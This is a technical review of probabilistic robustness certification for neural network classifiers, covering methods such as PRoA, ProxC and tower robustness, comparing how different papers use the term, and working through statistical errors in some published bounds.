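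Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks if it can calculate the probability of each case. In a high-dimensional problem, this means finding the probability that Gaussian noise satisfies many linear inequalities at once, which is slow. Their experiments instead estimate these probabilities from random samples, so the verdicts are subject to sampling error. Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

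In the experiments, each method had two minutes per problem to determine whether the network keeps its label with probability at least 0.95 (κ = 0.05). On an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, the better of two versions of BaB-prob decided 57% of the problems, while PROVEN and the method of Boetius and colleagues each decided 7%. Splitting the inputs worked better on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. The method of Boetius and colleagues decided 92% of those problems, compared with about 48% for BaB-prob.

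Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, return to dividing the inputs into boxes, but choose the boxes more carefully. They sample points to estimate where the output changes from safe to unsafe, then fit a decision tree that places the cuts along this boundary. A verifier checks every box, so a bad sample can slow the method but cannot make the bounds wrong.

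They tested safety properties of controllers under Gaussian noise, not image labels. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the intervals for the probability of a safe output were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide, and the narrowest ran from 98.5% to 100%. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the widest interval spanned 65 percentage points. Intervals like these can be enough to check whether the failure probability is within a tolerance of 10%, but even the narrowest can't distinguish a failure probability of zero from one in a hundred, let alone one in a million.

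### What a tolerance gains in accuracy

One reason to accept some failures is that full robustness costs accuracy when classes lie close together. Take again the inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label A below 0.5, label B above and ε = 0.05. No network can be fully robust at more than 90% of them. With uniform noise and a tolerance κ, an input passes if at most a share κ of its ball lies on the wrong side. A network that changes its label at 0.5 then passes at every input whose distance from 0.5 is at least

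ε(1 − 2κ).

With κ = 0.1 this distance is 0.04, and the network passes at 92% of inputs. No network that passes at inputs from both classes can do better. If an A input and a B input are closer than 0.08, their balls share more than 20% of their width, so any network would mislabel more than 10% of at least one ball.

Every input that passes here is also fully robust in a smaller ball, of radius 0.04 instead of 0.05. This does not hold for every network, because a network might mislabel a very thin strip right beside x and still pass. Smoothing the network with uniform noise from the ball removes such strips. Moving the input by a distance s replaces a share s/(2ε) of its ball, so label A keeps its majority as long as κ + s/(2ε) < 1/2, which is equivalent to s < ε(1 − 2κ). The smoothed classifier is therefore fully robust within radius ε(1 − 2κ) of any input that passes with κ below one half.

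The smaller ball shrinks as the number of pixels grows. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image move by s, the two balls share (1 − s/(2ε))⁷⁸⁴ of their volume. For κ = 0.01, the same argument guarantees full robustness only up to about 0.2% of ε. For the linear classifier with equal weights, the actual figure is about 5%.

In that linear classifier, a tolerance of κ = 0.01 excludes only inputs within 0.05ε of the boundary, whereas full robustness excludes all inputs within ε. If inputs are evenly spread near the boundary and full robustness excludes 10% of them, the tolerance excludes about 0.5%. Accuracy can rise this much because the tolerance accepts inputs between 0.05ε and ε from the boundary, which an attacker could still push across it.

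Training for probabilistic robustness may also do little to protect a network against attacks. Zhao reports that adding randomly perturbed inputs to the training data significantly improves probabilistic robustness, but that this method and two others designed for the same purpose give only limited protection against attacks. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the point in the ball with the highest loss. Zhao proposes searching for the widest region of failures instead, because removing a wide region most reduces the share of perturbations that cause failures. He leaves the algorithm for finding it to future work.

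### Which tolerance and which noise

Zhao defends the probabilistic definition by arguing that many systems operate in benign environments, where noise comes from sensors or weather. In his view, worst-case tests are often unnecessary there, and it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. Safety engineers already work this way. For example, they may set a limit on the probability that an emergency shutdown system fails when needed, because no such system is perfect.

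The argument depends on someone choosing κ for a reason. Wang and Tsiotras used 5% and Weng and colleagues used 0.01%, both as experimental settings. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second with independent noise, a failure share of 5% would mean 1.5 wrong labels every second. A share of 0.01% would mean one about every five and a half minutes, and one in a million would mean one about every nine hours. Whether any of these is acceptable depends on what the system does with a wrong label. Zhao accepts this, and lists among the open questions how to choose suitable risk thresholds and how to translate them from a whole system to its network.

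The noise distribution is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues object that earlier studies all assume a known distribution, although it is rarely known in practice, and that Gaussian and uniform noise are only examples. Real noise may be stronger in the dark parts of an image, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves, so a failure rate under uniform noise may not apply to either.

PROVEN avoids part of this problem because Hoeffding's inequality covers every kind of independent, symmetric noise within the given range. But blur and shadows change neighbouring pixels together, so their effects need not cancel out. In the linear classifier, even an accidental change that moved all pixels in the harmful direction would have the same effect as the attack.

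### Searching for unfavourable noise

Wang and colleagues propose to report the lowest probability over a whole set of noise distributions:

NPPR(x, y) = the minimum of P(h(x′) = y) over all distributions in the set.

Non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) is the probabilistic robustness under the worst distribution in a chosen set. Averaged over inputs, it provably lies between the share of fully robust inputs and the probabilistic robustness under any one distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution on the ball, NPPR equals the share of fully robust inputs, because the worst distribution for any other input puts all its probability on an adversarial example. The assessor therefore still has to decide which distributions are plausible, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

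In practice, Wang and colleagues train a small network to generate harmful noise. The network produces a mixture of Gaussian distributions, draws a coarse perturbation from the mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image and maps it into the ball. Training adjusts the mixture to make the classifier mislabel images as often as possible. After training, they draw new perturbations for the test images. The table gives the share of labels that stayed the same under this noise for two CIFAR-10 classifiers at ℓ∞ radius 16/255, counting only images that each classifier labels correctly without noise.

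| Noise or attack | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Learned noise | 76.3% | 86.8% |
| PGD, a gradient attack, with three steps | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ResNet18 predicts the same label under 97% of uniform perturbations, but AutoAttack changes the label of essentially every image. The choice of noise also affects which classifier looks better, since ResNet18 leads by about two points under uniform noise but trails by more than ten under learned noise.

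Random noise rarely changes labels at smaller radii. At a radius of 4/255, ResNet18 keeps 99.7% of its labels under uniform noise and 96.8% under learned noise, but only 35% under a ten-step PGD attack.

Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. It is lower than the results for uniform and Gaussian noise, but the training isn't guaranteed to find the worst distribution, even among mixtures of Gaussians, and their own results show that it doesn't. ResNet18 kept 64.9% of its labels at 16/255 when the noise could depend only on the correct label, and 76.3% when it could depend on both the label and the image. The second case includes every distribution allowed in the first, so its true minimum should be no higher than 64.9%.

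The comparison between the two classifiers has the same weakness. The small network normally bases its noise on features computed by the classifier under test. When Wang and colleagues used features from ResNet18 to attack ResNet50, ResNet50's score fell from 86.8% to 80.1%, and its lead over ResNet18 shrank from more than ten points to about four. A better search might shrink the lead further or reverse it.

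## Guarantees that combine several probabilities

Published robustness results often contain several probabilities, such as the share of test images that passed a check, the share of perturbations on which a passing image may still fail, and the confidence of the check. Each refers to something different, so a reader who merges them into one probability will misread the claim.

### Three numbers in one claim

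*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) tests networks against changes that a camera might produce, such as rotation, blur and colour shifts. The method draws random versions of one image, for example rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, and runs the network on each. It certifies the image if it can show that the network fails on less than a tolerated share of such versions, which the paper sets at 5%. For one 50-layer network, PRoA certified 57.8% of 500 ImageNet photographs under rotation, with a confidence of 99.99%.

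| Number | What varies | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 57.8% | The image | PRoA certified 289 of the 500 photographs |
| 5% | The rotation of one image | The network fails on fewer than 5% of random rotations of a certified photograph |
| 99.99% | The rotations that PRoA happens to draw | For any one photograph, PRoA reaches a wrong verdict with probability at most 0.01% |

The 99.99% applies to each photograph separately, so the probability that all 500 verdicts are right is at least 1 − 500 × 0.0001 = 95%. The 99.99% also doesn't cover generalizing from these photographs to new ones. The 95% interval for the share of all such photographs that PRoA would certify runs from about 53% to 62%.

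Zhang and colleagues reverse the inequality when they explain this result. They describe 57.8% as the share of photographs on which more than 5% of rotations would cause a failure, but PRoA certifies a photograph only if fewer than 5% would. Read literally, their sentence would mean that a higher percentage indicates a worse network. They state the inequality correctly when they explain a similar result on CIFAR-10.

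Guarantees that combine several probabilities are easy to get wrong. Mu and Lim complain that such a guarantee is a probability about a probability about a probability, and they propose replacing it with a single number.

PRoA draws rotations in batches and stops once the estimated failure share is clearly above or below 5%. Because every check adds another chance of error, Zhang and colleagues use a confidence interval wide enough to remain valid whenever sampling stops. If no rotation causes a failure, PRoA needs about 3,800 draws to certify the image at 99.99% confidence. An exact binomial test with a fixed number of draws would need 180.

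PRoA is also conservative because it counts a rotation as a failure if any label's score shifts by at least half the gap between the two highest scores. The predicted label cannot change without such a shift, but the shift does not always change it, so PRoA tends to overestimate the share of rotations that change the predicted label.

Raising the confidence has little effect on the certified share. For one CIFAR-10 network under changes of scale, the share fell from 67.1% to 63.3% when the confidence rose from 99.99% to 1 − 10⁻³⁰. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images with at most 10,000 draws each, PRoA certified 434, rejected 52 and left 14 undecided, so most images were evidently far from the 5% threshold.

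### How errors add up over a test set

A small error rate per image can still produce errors somewhere in a large test set. If we run a verifier with α = 0.001 on 500 pairs, the expected number of false certificates is at most 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one false certificate can be as high as 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%. For 10,000 pairs, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, the limit on the expected number rises to 10, and the probability of at least one can be close to 1.

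Someone who needs every certificate to be right can divide the error rate among the runs. With α = 0.000002 for each of 500 runs, the chance of any false certificate is at most 0.001. With 100,000 noisy copies, this reduces the largest radius that the smoothing procedure CERTIFY can certify by only about 4%.

Certified accuracy needs a much smaller correction, because a few false certificates hardly change the percentage. Cohen and colleagues show how to turn the certified accuracy measured with CERTIFY into a lower bound on the true certified accuracy that holds with high probability over CERTIFY's random draws. They found the difference negligible for small α, so they report the uncorrected figure.

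By a rough calculation, the probability of more than three false certificates in 500 independent runs with α = 0.001 is at most about 0.2%. CERTIFY certified 245 of 500 ImageNet images (49%) at radius 0.5. If three of these certificates were false, the share of images with valid certificates would be 48.4%. The choice of images adds more uncertainty, since the 95% interval for a share of 49% among 500 images extends 4.4 percentage points each way.

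The correction would be large if α were set too high. With α = 0.1, up to 50 of the 500 runs could be expected to produce a false certificate, so false certificates might account for about 10 percentage points of a reported 49% share.

### From pointwise to marginal guarantees

CERTIFY's error rate holds for each individual input, so it is a pointwise guarantee. A marginal guarantee holds only on average over inputs drawn from a distribution. It is weaker, but it can be far easier to obtain.

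*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the smoothing certificate with a quick check called ProxC. ProxC adds noise to the input once, runs the network on the result and approves the input if the network's confidence in the label exceeds a threshold. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so each input takes 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000.

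The threshold comes from a calibration set of 200 to 500 images, without labels, from the same source as the future inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full smoothing certificate on every calibration image. An image that passes cannot become a false approval, because no perturbation within the radius can change its label. They then apply the quick check to the rest and choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

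(1 + number of uncertified images approved) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where n is the number of calibration images, r the radius, σ the size of the noise and α the limit on false approvals. The extra 1 allows for the new input, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

The right-hand side is smaller than α because an attacker can make approval more likely by moving the input. Since the check adds noise, the argument behind randomised smoothing bounds how much a move of length r can help. With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the right-hand side is 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, the check may then approve at most 12 of the uncertified ones.

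This allowance soon runs out as the radius grows. At r = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.41%, which allows one uncertified image among 500. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, but the extra 1 contributes 0.2%, so no input can pass the check. This would explain why Zargarbashi and colleagues list no result for this version at that radius. They also describe a version that samples more heavily during calibration, which some inputs can pass at r = 0.75.

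### Approved and flipped

The ProxC guarantee is that, for any perturbation of length at most r,

P(the label has changed and the check approves) ≤ α.

The probability covers the calibration set, the new image and the noise. It is a joint probability, so it is a share of all inputs and not of the approved ones. To get a limit for approved inputs, we have to divide by the share that the check approves:

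P(the label has changed given approval) ≤ α / P(approval).

On ImageNet, with α = 5% and a 50-layer network, the figures were:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified by smoothing | Approved by ProxC | Measured false approvals, as a share of all images | Approvals that could be flips under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% | 10.8% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% | 17.2% |

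The last column assumes that the approval rate stays the same under attack. If an attack at radius 0.14 reduced approvals from 56% to 40%, the limit would be 12.5% instead of 8.9%.

The measured rate of false approvals is much lower than the limit and probably still overestimates the true rate. It appears to count every approved image that smoothing failed to certify, even if no attacker could change the image's label. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried running the smoothing certificate whenever the quick check rejected an image. At radius 0.14, this combination accepted 72.35% of images, compared with 70.06% for smoothing alone. The difference of 2.29 points equals the measured rate of false approvals, so the combination seems to add only images with no proof of robustness.

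A joint guarantee can hold trivially if the check approves very few inputs. In an experiment on news articles, an attacker could insert up to five tokens (words or parts of words), and the check approved 4.5% of the articles. With α at its usual 5%, the guarantee would hold even if every approval were a flip.

False approvals may also be concentrated in one kind of input. Suppose 4% of photographs show a street at night, the check approves all of them, and an attacker can change the label of each one. If nothing else goes wrong, the joint probability is 4% and the guarantee holds, although an approval of a night-time photograph is worthless. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker does not choose which clean images arrive, and warn that the error rate can exceed α in rare classes. With CERTIFY, the error rate is at most α on every photograph, even if an attacker looks for difficult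 ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can exceed the 5% limit. For a larger network at radius 0, the measured rate was 5.79%.

At radius 0.14, ProxC approved and the network correctly labelled 48.5% of images. Smoothing reached 56.1%, and the best deterministic certificate that Zargarbashi and colleagues list reached 41.2% with one run of a different network. Whether the reduced computation justifies ProxC's weaker guarantee depends on the use. Someone who audits a large image collection may care only about the overall error rate, which ProxC limits. But the average over other inputs provides little information for a decision about one patient or one vehicle.

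### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim propose to summarise robustness in one probability that averages over pairs and perturbations together. They call it tower robustness:

TR = P(h(x′) = y), where (x, y) comes from D and x′ is a random point in the perturbation ball of x.

The name comes from the tower law, which lets us compute an average in stages. For each pair, we find the share of perturbations that the network labels correctly, then average these shares over the pairs.

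Suppose again that the network in the running example mislabelled 60 of the 1,000 test inputs. With invented shares of correctly labelled perturbations, the calculation is:

| Group | Pairs | Perturbations labelled correctly | Contribution to TR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 450 | 100% | 0.450 |
| Undecided | 200 | 99.99% | 0.200 |
| Attack succeeded | 290 | 99% | 0.287 |
| Mislabelled at x | 60 | 10% | 0.006 |

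Tower robustness is about 94%, while certified accuracy is 45%. Most of the difference comes from pairs where the attack succeeded but random perturbations rarely do harm.

Certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on tower robustness. For a certified pair, the network labels every perturbation correctly, so the correct share is 1. For any other pair, certified accuracy adds 0, and the correct share can't be lower than that. Averaging over pairs gives

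P(certified) ≤ P(robust) ≤ TR.

Mu and Lim also describe tower robustness as ordinary accuracy on a blurred distribution, in which each input moves to a random point in its ball and keeps its label. The highest possible tower robustness is therefore 100% minus the Bayes error of the blurred distribution. In the earlier example with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, this maximum is 97.5%, compared with 90% for full robustness.

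Mu and Lim prefer this measure partly because full robustness is so strict that P(robust) is usually low. P(robust) is also the same whether a pair has one adversarial example or a ball full of them. Tower robustness distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could find the failures. A network with an adversarial example in every ball can have a tower robustness close to 1, as the linear classifier with one failure in a million showed.

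### Bounds without κ and α

Mu and Lim use a tolerance κ and an error rate α to calculate bounds on tower robustness, although neither is part of its definition. For each pair, they draw n perturbations and count the failures to test whether the failure share is at most κ. The pair passes if a failure share of exactly κ would produce that many failures or fewer with probability at most α. With κ = α = 0.1, a pair with no failures needs 22 draws to pass, because 0.9²² ≈ 0.098.

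Let P_κ be the true share of pairs with a failure share of at most κ. Each of these pairs contributes at least 1 − κ to the average, and every other pair contributes at least 0. In the other direction, each of them contributes at most 1, and every other pair less than 1 − κ. So

(1 − κ)·P_κ ≤ TR ≤ 1 − κ(1 − P_κ).

This range can be wide. For rotations of up to 35 degrees and κ = 5%, Zhang and colleagues used PRoA to certify 32.0% of CIFAR-10 images on an ordinarily trained network. If we take this as P_κ, the average accuracy over images and rotations must lie between 30.4% and 96.6%. They measured 76.8% accuracy under random rotations. In a grid search over the angles, the network labelled only 26.9% of the images correctly at every angle tested.

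The test can be wrong, so Mu and Lim replace P_κ with bounds based on q, the share of pairs that pass the test. Their final result is

(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α) < TR < 1 − κ + κq/(1 − α).

Raising the tolerance κ lets more pairs pass, which inflates the reported share of passing pairs, but it also reduces the factor 1 − κ in the lower bound. Suppose 90% of pairs pass at κ = 0.1 and 88% at κ = 0.01. Ignoring test errors, the lower bounds are 81% and about 87%, so the stricter setting gives the better guarantee.

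The bounds can also include deterministic certificates. A certified pair contributes 1, and a pair the verifier can't decide contributes at least 1 − κ if it passes the test. If 480 of the 550 uncertified pairs in the running example had a failure share of at most 1%, tower robustness would be at least 0.45 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 92.5%.

### Errors in the derivation

The step that removes α contains a sign error. Let s be the probability that a pair passes although its failure share is above κ, and t the probability that a pair does not pass although its failure share is at most κ. The law of total probability gives

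q = (1 − t)·P_κ + s·(1 − P_κ), and therefore P_κ = (q − s)/(1 − t − s).

Mu and Lim's denominator, 1 − t + s, has a sign error. With the correct sign and s and t at most α, P_κ is at least (q − α)/(1 − α), whereas they obtain (q − α)/(1 + α). Their lower bound is still valid but smaller than necessary. If 90% of pairs pass at κ = α = 0.1, the published formula guarantees a tower robustness of 65%, and the corrected one guarantees 80%.

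The upper bound has a more serious problem because it requires t to be at most α. When α = 0.1, the test must therefore pass at least 90% of the pairs that should pass. It cannot do this for pairs whose failure share is close to κ. A pair whose failure share is exactly κ should pass, but the test passes it with probability at most α, so t is at least 0.9.

More draws help only when a pair's true failure share is some distance from κ, and no finite number is enough for every pair. With κ = α = 0.1, the usual sample-size formula, which Mu and Lim cite, gives about 180 draws for a true failure share of 5%, 5,600 for 9% and 590,000 for 9.9%.

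With few draws, the upper bound can be false. Suppose the failure share is 5% at every pair, so tower robustness is 95%. With 22 draws, a pair passes with probability 0.95²² ≈ 0.32, and the formula gives an upper bound of 93.6%, which is too low. With about 180 draws, roughly 90% of pairs would pass and the upper bound would hold. The lower bound doesn't depend on t and holds in both cases.

Mu and Lim also misread a confidence interval in an example they use to recommend their exact test. A network mislabels 2 of 30 random perturbations, and they ask whether this shows a failure share of at most 1%. The exact test correctly provides no evidence for this. They report that the Agresti–Coull interval wrongly does, because its lower limit is 1.5%. But a lower limit above 1% suggests that the failure share is too high. To show that the share is at most 1%, the upper limit would have to be below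 1%. Here it is about 19%, so the interval agrees with the exact test that there is no such evidence.

We can avoid all of this by estimating tower robustness directly, drawing one random perturbation for each of 10,000 test images and counting the correct labels. If 94.3% are correct, the 95% confidence interval extends less than half a percentage point in each direction. The bounds need at least 22 draws per image at κ = α = 0.1, and if 90% of images pass, they only place tower robustness between 65% and 100%. A binomial confidence interval already controls the variance of estimates, which is the reason Mu and Lim give for introducing the bounds.

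### Results for six training methods

Mu and Lim calculated their bounds for networks from six training methods, using all 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ radius was 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. One method was ordinary training, and three others (PGD training, TRADES and MART) use adversarial examples. CVaR training minimises the average loss over the worst fraction of random perturbations. Small-box training aims to produce networks that a deterministic verifier can certify.

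On CIFAR-10, CVaR training had the highest lower bound, at more than 90.6%, followed by PGD training at slightly above 80%. On MNIST, all methods except ordinary and small-box training had high lower bounds. The bounds for small-box training remained among the lowest even when Mu and Lim combined its deterministic certificates with tests on the remaining pairs.

The 90.6% cannot come from the default setting of κ = α = 0.1. Even if every pair passed, the published lower bound would be 0.9 × 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.74, and correcting the sign would raise it only to 0.90. Mu and Lim show that the lower bound grows as κ and α shrink, and they found that reducing κ raised it more than reducing α. The 90.6% therefore presumably comes from smaller values, which would have to be about 3% or less if κ and α were equal.

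Good results for CVaR training are unsurprising, since it trains on random perturbations and tower robustness measures accuracy on them. The lower bounds don't prove that its network has the higher tower robustness, because a network with a lower bound of 80% could have a true value of 95%. Comparing the networks would require estimating their tower robustness directly.

### Total statistical robustness

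Averages of this kind existed before tower robustness. Zhao describes total statistical robustness, which he traces to a paper from 2021:

TSR = P(h(x′) = h(x)), with x drawn from D and x′ from a stated distribution of perturbations around x.

Total statistical robustness compares the label at x′ with the network's own label at x, whereas tower robustness compares it with the correct label. A network that labels every digit as 1 has a total statistical robustness of 100%, but its tower robustness is about 10% if all ten digits are equally common.

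The two measures can differ only on pairs where the network mislabels x, so the gap between them is never larger than the network's ordinary error rate. In the running example, that rate is 6%. If the network keeps its wrong label on 85% of perturbations at the 60 mislabelled pairs, total statistical robustness is 98.8% and tower robustness is 94.3%. A user who wants correct answers would probably prefer tower robustness, but estimating it requires labelled data. Total statistical robustness can be estimated from inputs alone, so it is easier to measure on a system already in use.

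Zhao notes that other researchers call the same average "reliability" and link it to the operational profile, a software engineering term for the distribution of inputs that a system will receive in use. They divide the input space into regions and then estimate this profile from data. If messy handwriting makes up half of a test set but 80% of a customer's mail, this approach gives the messy digits a weight of 80%.

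## How the literature uses the term, and why the uses differ

Zhao lists 15 papers on evaluating probabilistic robustness, all from 2019 or later. Ten of them measure how often random perturbations of a single input leave the network's output unchanged. The output is usually a label, but one paper deals with explanations of a network's decisions, and another with the pictures a text-to-image model produces when random characters in the prompt change. The other five measure something else, such as an average over inputs.

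The perturbation sense is therefore the most common in this group of papers. But control engineers were using "probabilistic robustness" to mean something different at least ten years before Reluplex, and researchers who study networks with random weights have added further meanings.

### The older use in control theory

A controller keeps another system, such as an engine or an aircraft, behaving as it should. Engineers call that system the plant and design the controller from a model of the plant, but the model's parameters are never exactly right. In classical robust control, engineers look for the largest parameter error that the controller can tolerate in every direction. This worst-case radius is much like the critical ε of an input.

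Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, build on an alternative that they credit to Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo. The controller stays fixed, and the plant's parameters are random. For each radius ρ, the quantity of interest is

P(ρ) = the share of parameter values within distance ρ of the model's values at which the plant meets its requirement, such as stability.

The "probabilistic robustness margin" is the largest radius at which this share stays above a chosen level. Chen and colleagues describe the philosophy behind such methods as a willingness "to sacrifice cases of extreme uncertainty".

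The share of parameter values that give stability and the worst-case radius can rank two controllers in opposite orders. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a plant has two uncertain parameters, which are modeled as −10 and 50. Controller A keeps the plant stable if neither parameter is off by more than 49.6, while the limit for controller B is 46.4, so A is more robust by the worst-case measure. But if the errors can be as large as 60, Chen and colleagues' formulas give stability at about 84% of parameter values for A and 92.5% for B.

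Control theorists also have an argument for using the uniform distribution. If errors in all directions are equally likely and small errors are at least as likely as large ones, the error distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions on balls of different sizes. The probability of success is then an average of P(ρ) over radii up to the largest possible error, so it cannot be lower than the smallest P(ρ) in that range.

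P(ρ) is not always smallest at the largest radius. If a system with one parameter fails only for errors of size between 1.0 and 1.1, P(ρ) is 91% at radius 1.1 and 95% at radius 2. In the toy network with lead 1.5 − |x|, P(ρ) never rises as the radius grows, so its smallest value up to radius 1.8 is the 83.3% it reaches there. The network therefore returns the correct label with probability at least 83.3% under every noise distribution of this shape up to that radius. Blur and shadows don't have this shape, because they favour some directions over others.

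A percentage in control theory also describes a different kind of failure from a percentage in neural network certification. Each machine has its own parameter error, which usually stays the same. If parameters are uniformly distributed and a controller works for 99.9% of them, about one machine in a thousand is unstable every time it runs. But when a network labels 99.9% of the noisy versions of an image correctly, every copy of the network fails on the same 0.1%.

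### Networks with random weights

The network itself can also be random. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. A Monte Carlo dropout network switches off some of its units at random each time it computes an answer. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) covers both kinds and uses the term "probabilistic specifications", in which the weights, the input or both may be random.

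They contrast their own approach with the "probabilistic safety" of Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), who require that

P(a network with random weights gives a safe output at every x in the set) ≥ p_min.

The set could be a perturbation ball, and a safe output could be the correct label. A weaker requirement puts the probability inside the condition on x:

for every x in the set, P(a network with random weights gives a safe output at x) ≥ p_min.

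The first probability can be 0 even when the second is at least 99.9%. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely sets of weights. Each gives a network with one small region of adversarial examples in the ball, and no two of these regions overlap. None of the networks is robust, so the first probability is 0. At any point in the ball, however, at most one network is wrong, so the second probability is at least 99.9% everywhere. An attacker who sees the weights before choosing a perturbation always succeeds, while one who must choose first succeeds with probability at most 0.1%.

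Berrada and colleagues consider the weaker requirement more practical because users of Bayesian networks average predictions over many draws of the weights. In the example, a vote among all 1,000 networks would be correct at every point in the ball. For classification, Berrada and colleagues therefore check that the correct label has the highest average score throughout the ball.

Berrada and colleagues combine two probabilities when they report the percentage of images that they can certify as "robust with probability 1". For a Bayesian network with one layer of 512 units, they certified 74.6% of 500 MNIST images, compared with 60.2% for an earlier method. The percentage is a share of images, while "probability 1" apparently refers to the weights, since the bounds in the proof hold for every possible draw of the weights. To make such bounds possible, they cut off each weight's bell curve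 at three standard deviations.

Other researchers estimate similar probabilities by sampling the weights. This makes the verifier itself random, so its result has an error rate in addition to the probability over weights.

### A verdict with a stated meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, explain exactly what each answer from their verifier means. They test compilers, which translate a trained network into faster code. A compiler may change the order of additions, which changes the rounding, so the compiled network may give some inputs a different label. The verifier draws random perturbations of an input and runs both versions of the network on each. Let p be the probability that the two labels differ. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error rate δ, and the verifier gives one of three answers:

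- YES: p is at most θ.
- NO: p is greater than θ + η.
- NONE: there is too little evidence for either claim.

A wrong YES and a wrong NO each have probability at most δ. With θ = η = 0.001 and a true p of 0.0015, both YES and NO would be wrong, so the verifier should answer NONE. An earlier method that Li, Zhang and colleagues use for comparison allows either answer for such values of p. With δ = 0.001, the verifier needs about 6,900 draws without a disagreement to answer YES, and somewhat more if it checks the results repeatedly along the way.

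Li, Zhang and colleagues call these limits "frequentist guarantees, not posterior probabilities of individual verdicts". A YES with δ = 0.001 does not mean that p is below the threshold with probability 99.9%, for the same reason that α is not the share of certificates that are false. In 840 checks with θ = 0.001, the verifier answered YES 817 times, NONE 19 times and NO 4 times. Even where it answered YES, the two versions may disagree on some perturbations.

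The same procedure can also test robustness if the event changes. The robustness test compares the compiled network's label for the perturbed input with the original network's label for the clean one, rather than comparing the two versions on the same perturbed input. If a perturbation makes both versions classify a 7 as a 1, they agree with each other, but the robustness test counts a failure. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the radius from the robustness test mostly reflected the network's own sensitivity and gave little information about the compiler.

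### The uses side by side

The table compares these works with others from earlier sections. It also includes *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), which reviews more than 400 papers, including 15 standards. The survey adopts the term "corruption robustness" from a German standard, DIN SPEC 92001-2, for robustness to accidental changes such as blur, rain and transmission errors.

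| Work | Phrase | What is random | What is fixed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | "probabilistic robustness margin" | The plant's parameters | The controller | The plant meets its requirement |
| Mangal and colleagues | "probabilistically robust" | Two inputs from D | The network | The scores of two nearby inputs differ by little |
| Weng and colleagues | "a probabilistic approach" | The perturbation | The network and the input | The correct label stays ahead of a rival |
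| Li and colleagues | "probabilistic verification" | The verifier's draws | The network, the pair and the radius | The verifier refuses to certify a pair that is not robust |
| Wicker and colleagues | "probabilistic safety" | The weights | The set of inputs | The output is safe for every input in the set |
| Berrada and colleagues | "probabilistic specifications" | The weights, the input or both | The set of allowed input distributions | The outputs meet a condition, often on their average |
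| Wang, Ai and colleagues | "corruption robustness" | Accidental changes to the data | The network | The network still gives correct answers |
| Zhao | "probabilistic robustness" | The perturbation | The network and the input | The label stays the same |
| Brau and colleagues | "robust accuracy" | The pair | The network and the radius | The label is correct and constant throughout the ball |
| Mu and Lim | "probabilistic robust accuracy" | The pair and the perturbations that the test draws | The network, the radius, κ and α | The pair passes a test for a failure share of at most κ |
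| Li, Zhang and colleagues | "probabilistic verification" | The perturbations that the verifier draws | Both versions of the network and the input | The two versions give different labels |

### What "probabilistic" describes

"Probabilistic verification" appears twice in the table with different meanings. Li and colleagues use it for verifying full robustness, where only the verifier involves chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues use it for verifying a limit on a probability, with a verifier that can also be wrong with probability δ.

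In Zhao's "probabilistic robustness", "probabilistic" describes the property, which allows some perturbations to change the label. Wang, Ai and colleagues write of "statistical verification for probabilistic robustness", using "statistical" for the method and "probabilistic" for the property. Mu and Lim apply "probabilistic" to an estimate, calling certified accuracy "fundamentally probabilistic in nature" because it estimates a probability over pairs.

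The phrase "probabilistic robustness verification" is ambiguous. It could mean verifying a property called probabilistic robustness, or verifying robustness by a probabilistic method. Li and colleagues call randomised smoothing a kind of "probabilistic robustness verification", and their definition shows that they mean the second, but a reader who sees only the phrase cannot tell. Zhao uses "evaluation" for certification, verification and assessment alike, "without distinguishing their subtle differences".

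The property and the method vary independently, so all four combinations exist:

| | The verifier does not sample | The verifier samples |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation may change the label | Reluplex | CERTIFY, for a smoothed classifier |
| A small share of perturbations may change the label | PROVEN | PRoA |

Whether a method draws random perturbations therefore does not show which property it checks.

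### The meanings of "confidence"

Papers may also call a probability "confidence", but this term is no clearer. Li and colleagues use it for the scores a network gives to labels, which can be high even when the network is wrong, and for a verifier's "confidence level", which is 1 − α (99.9%, for example). In PROVEN, it means a share of perturbations.

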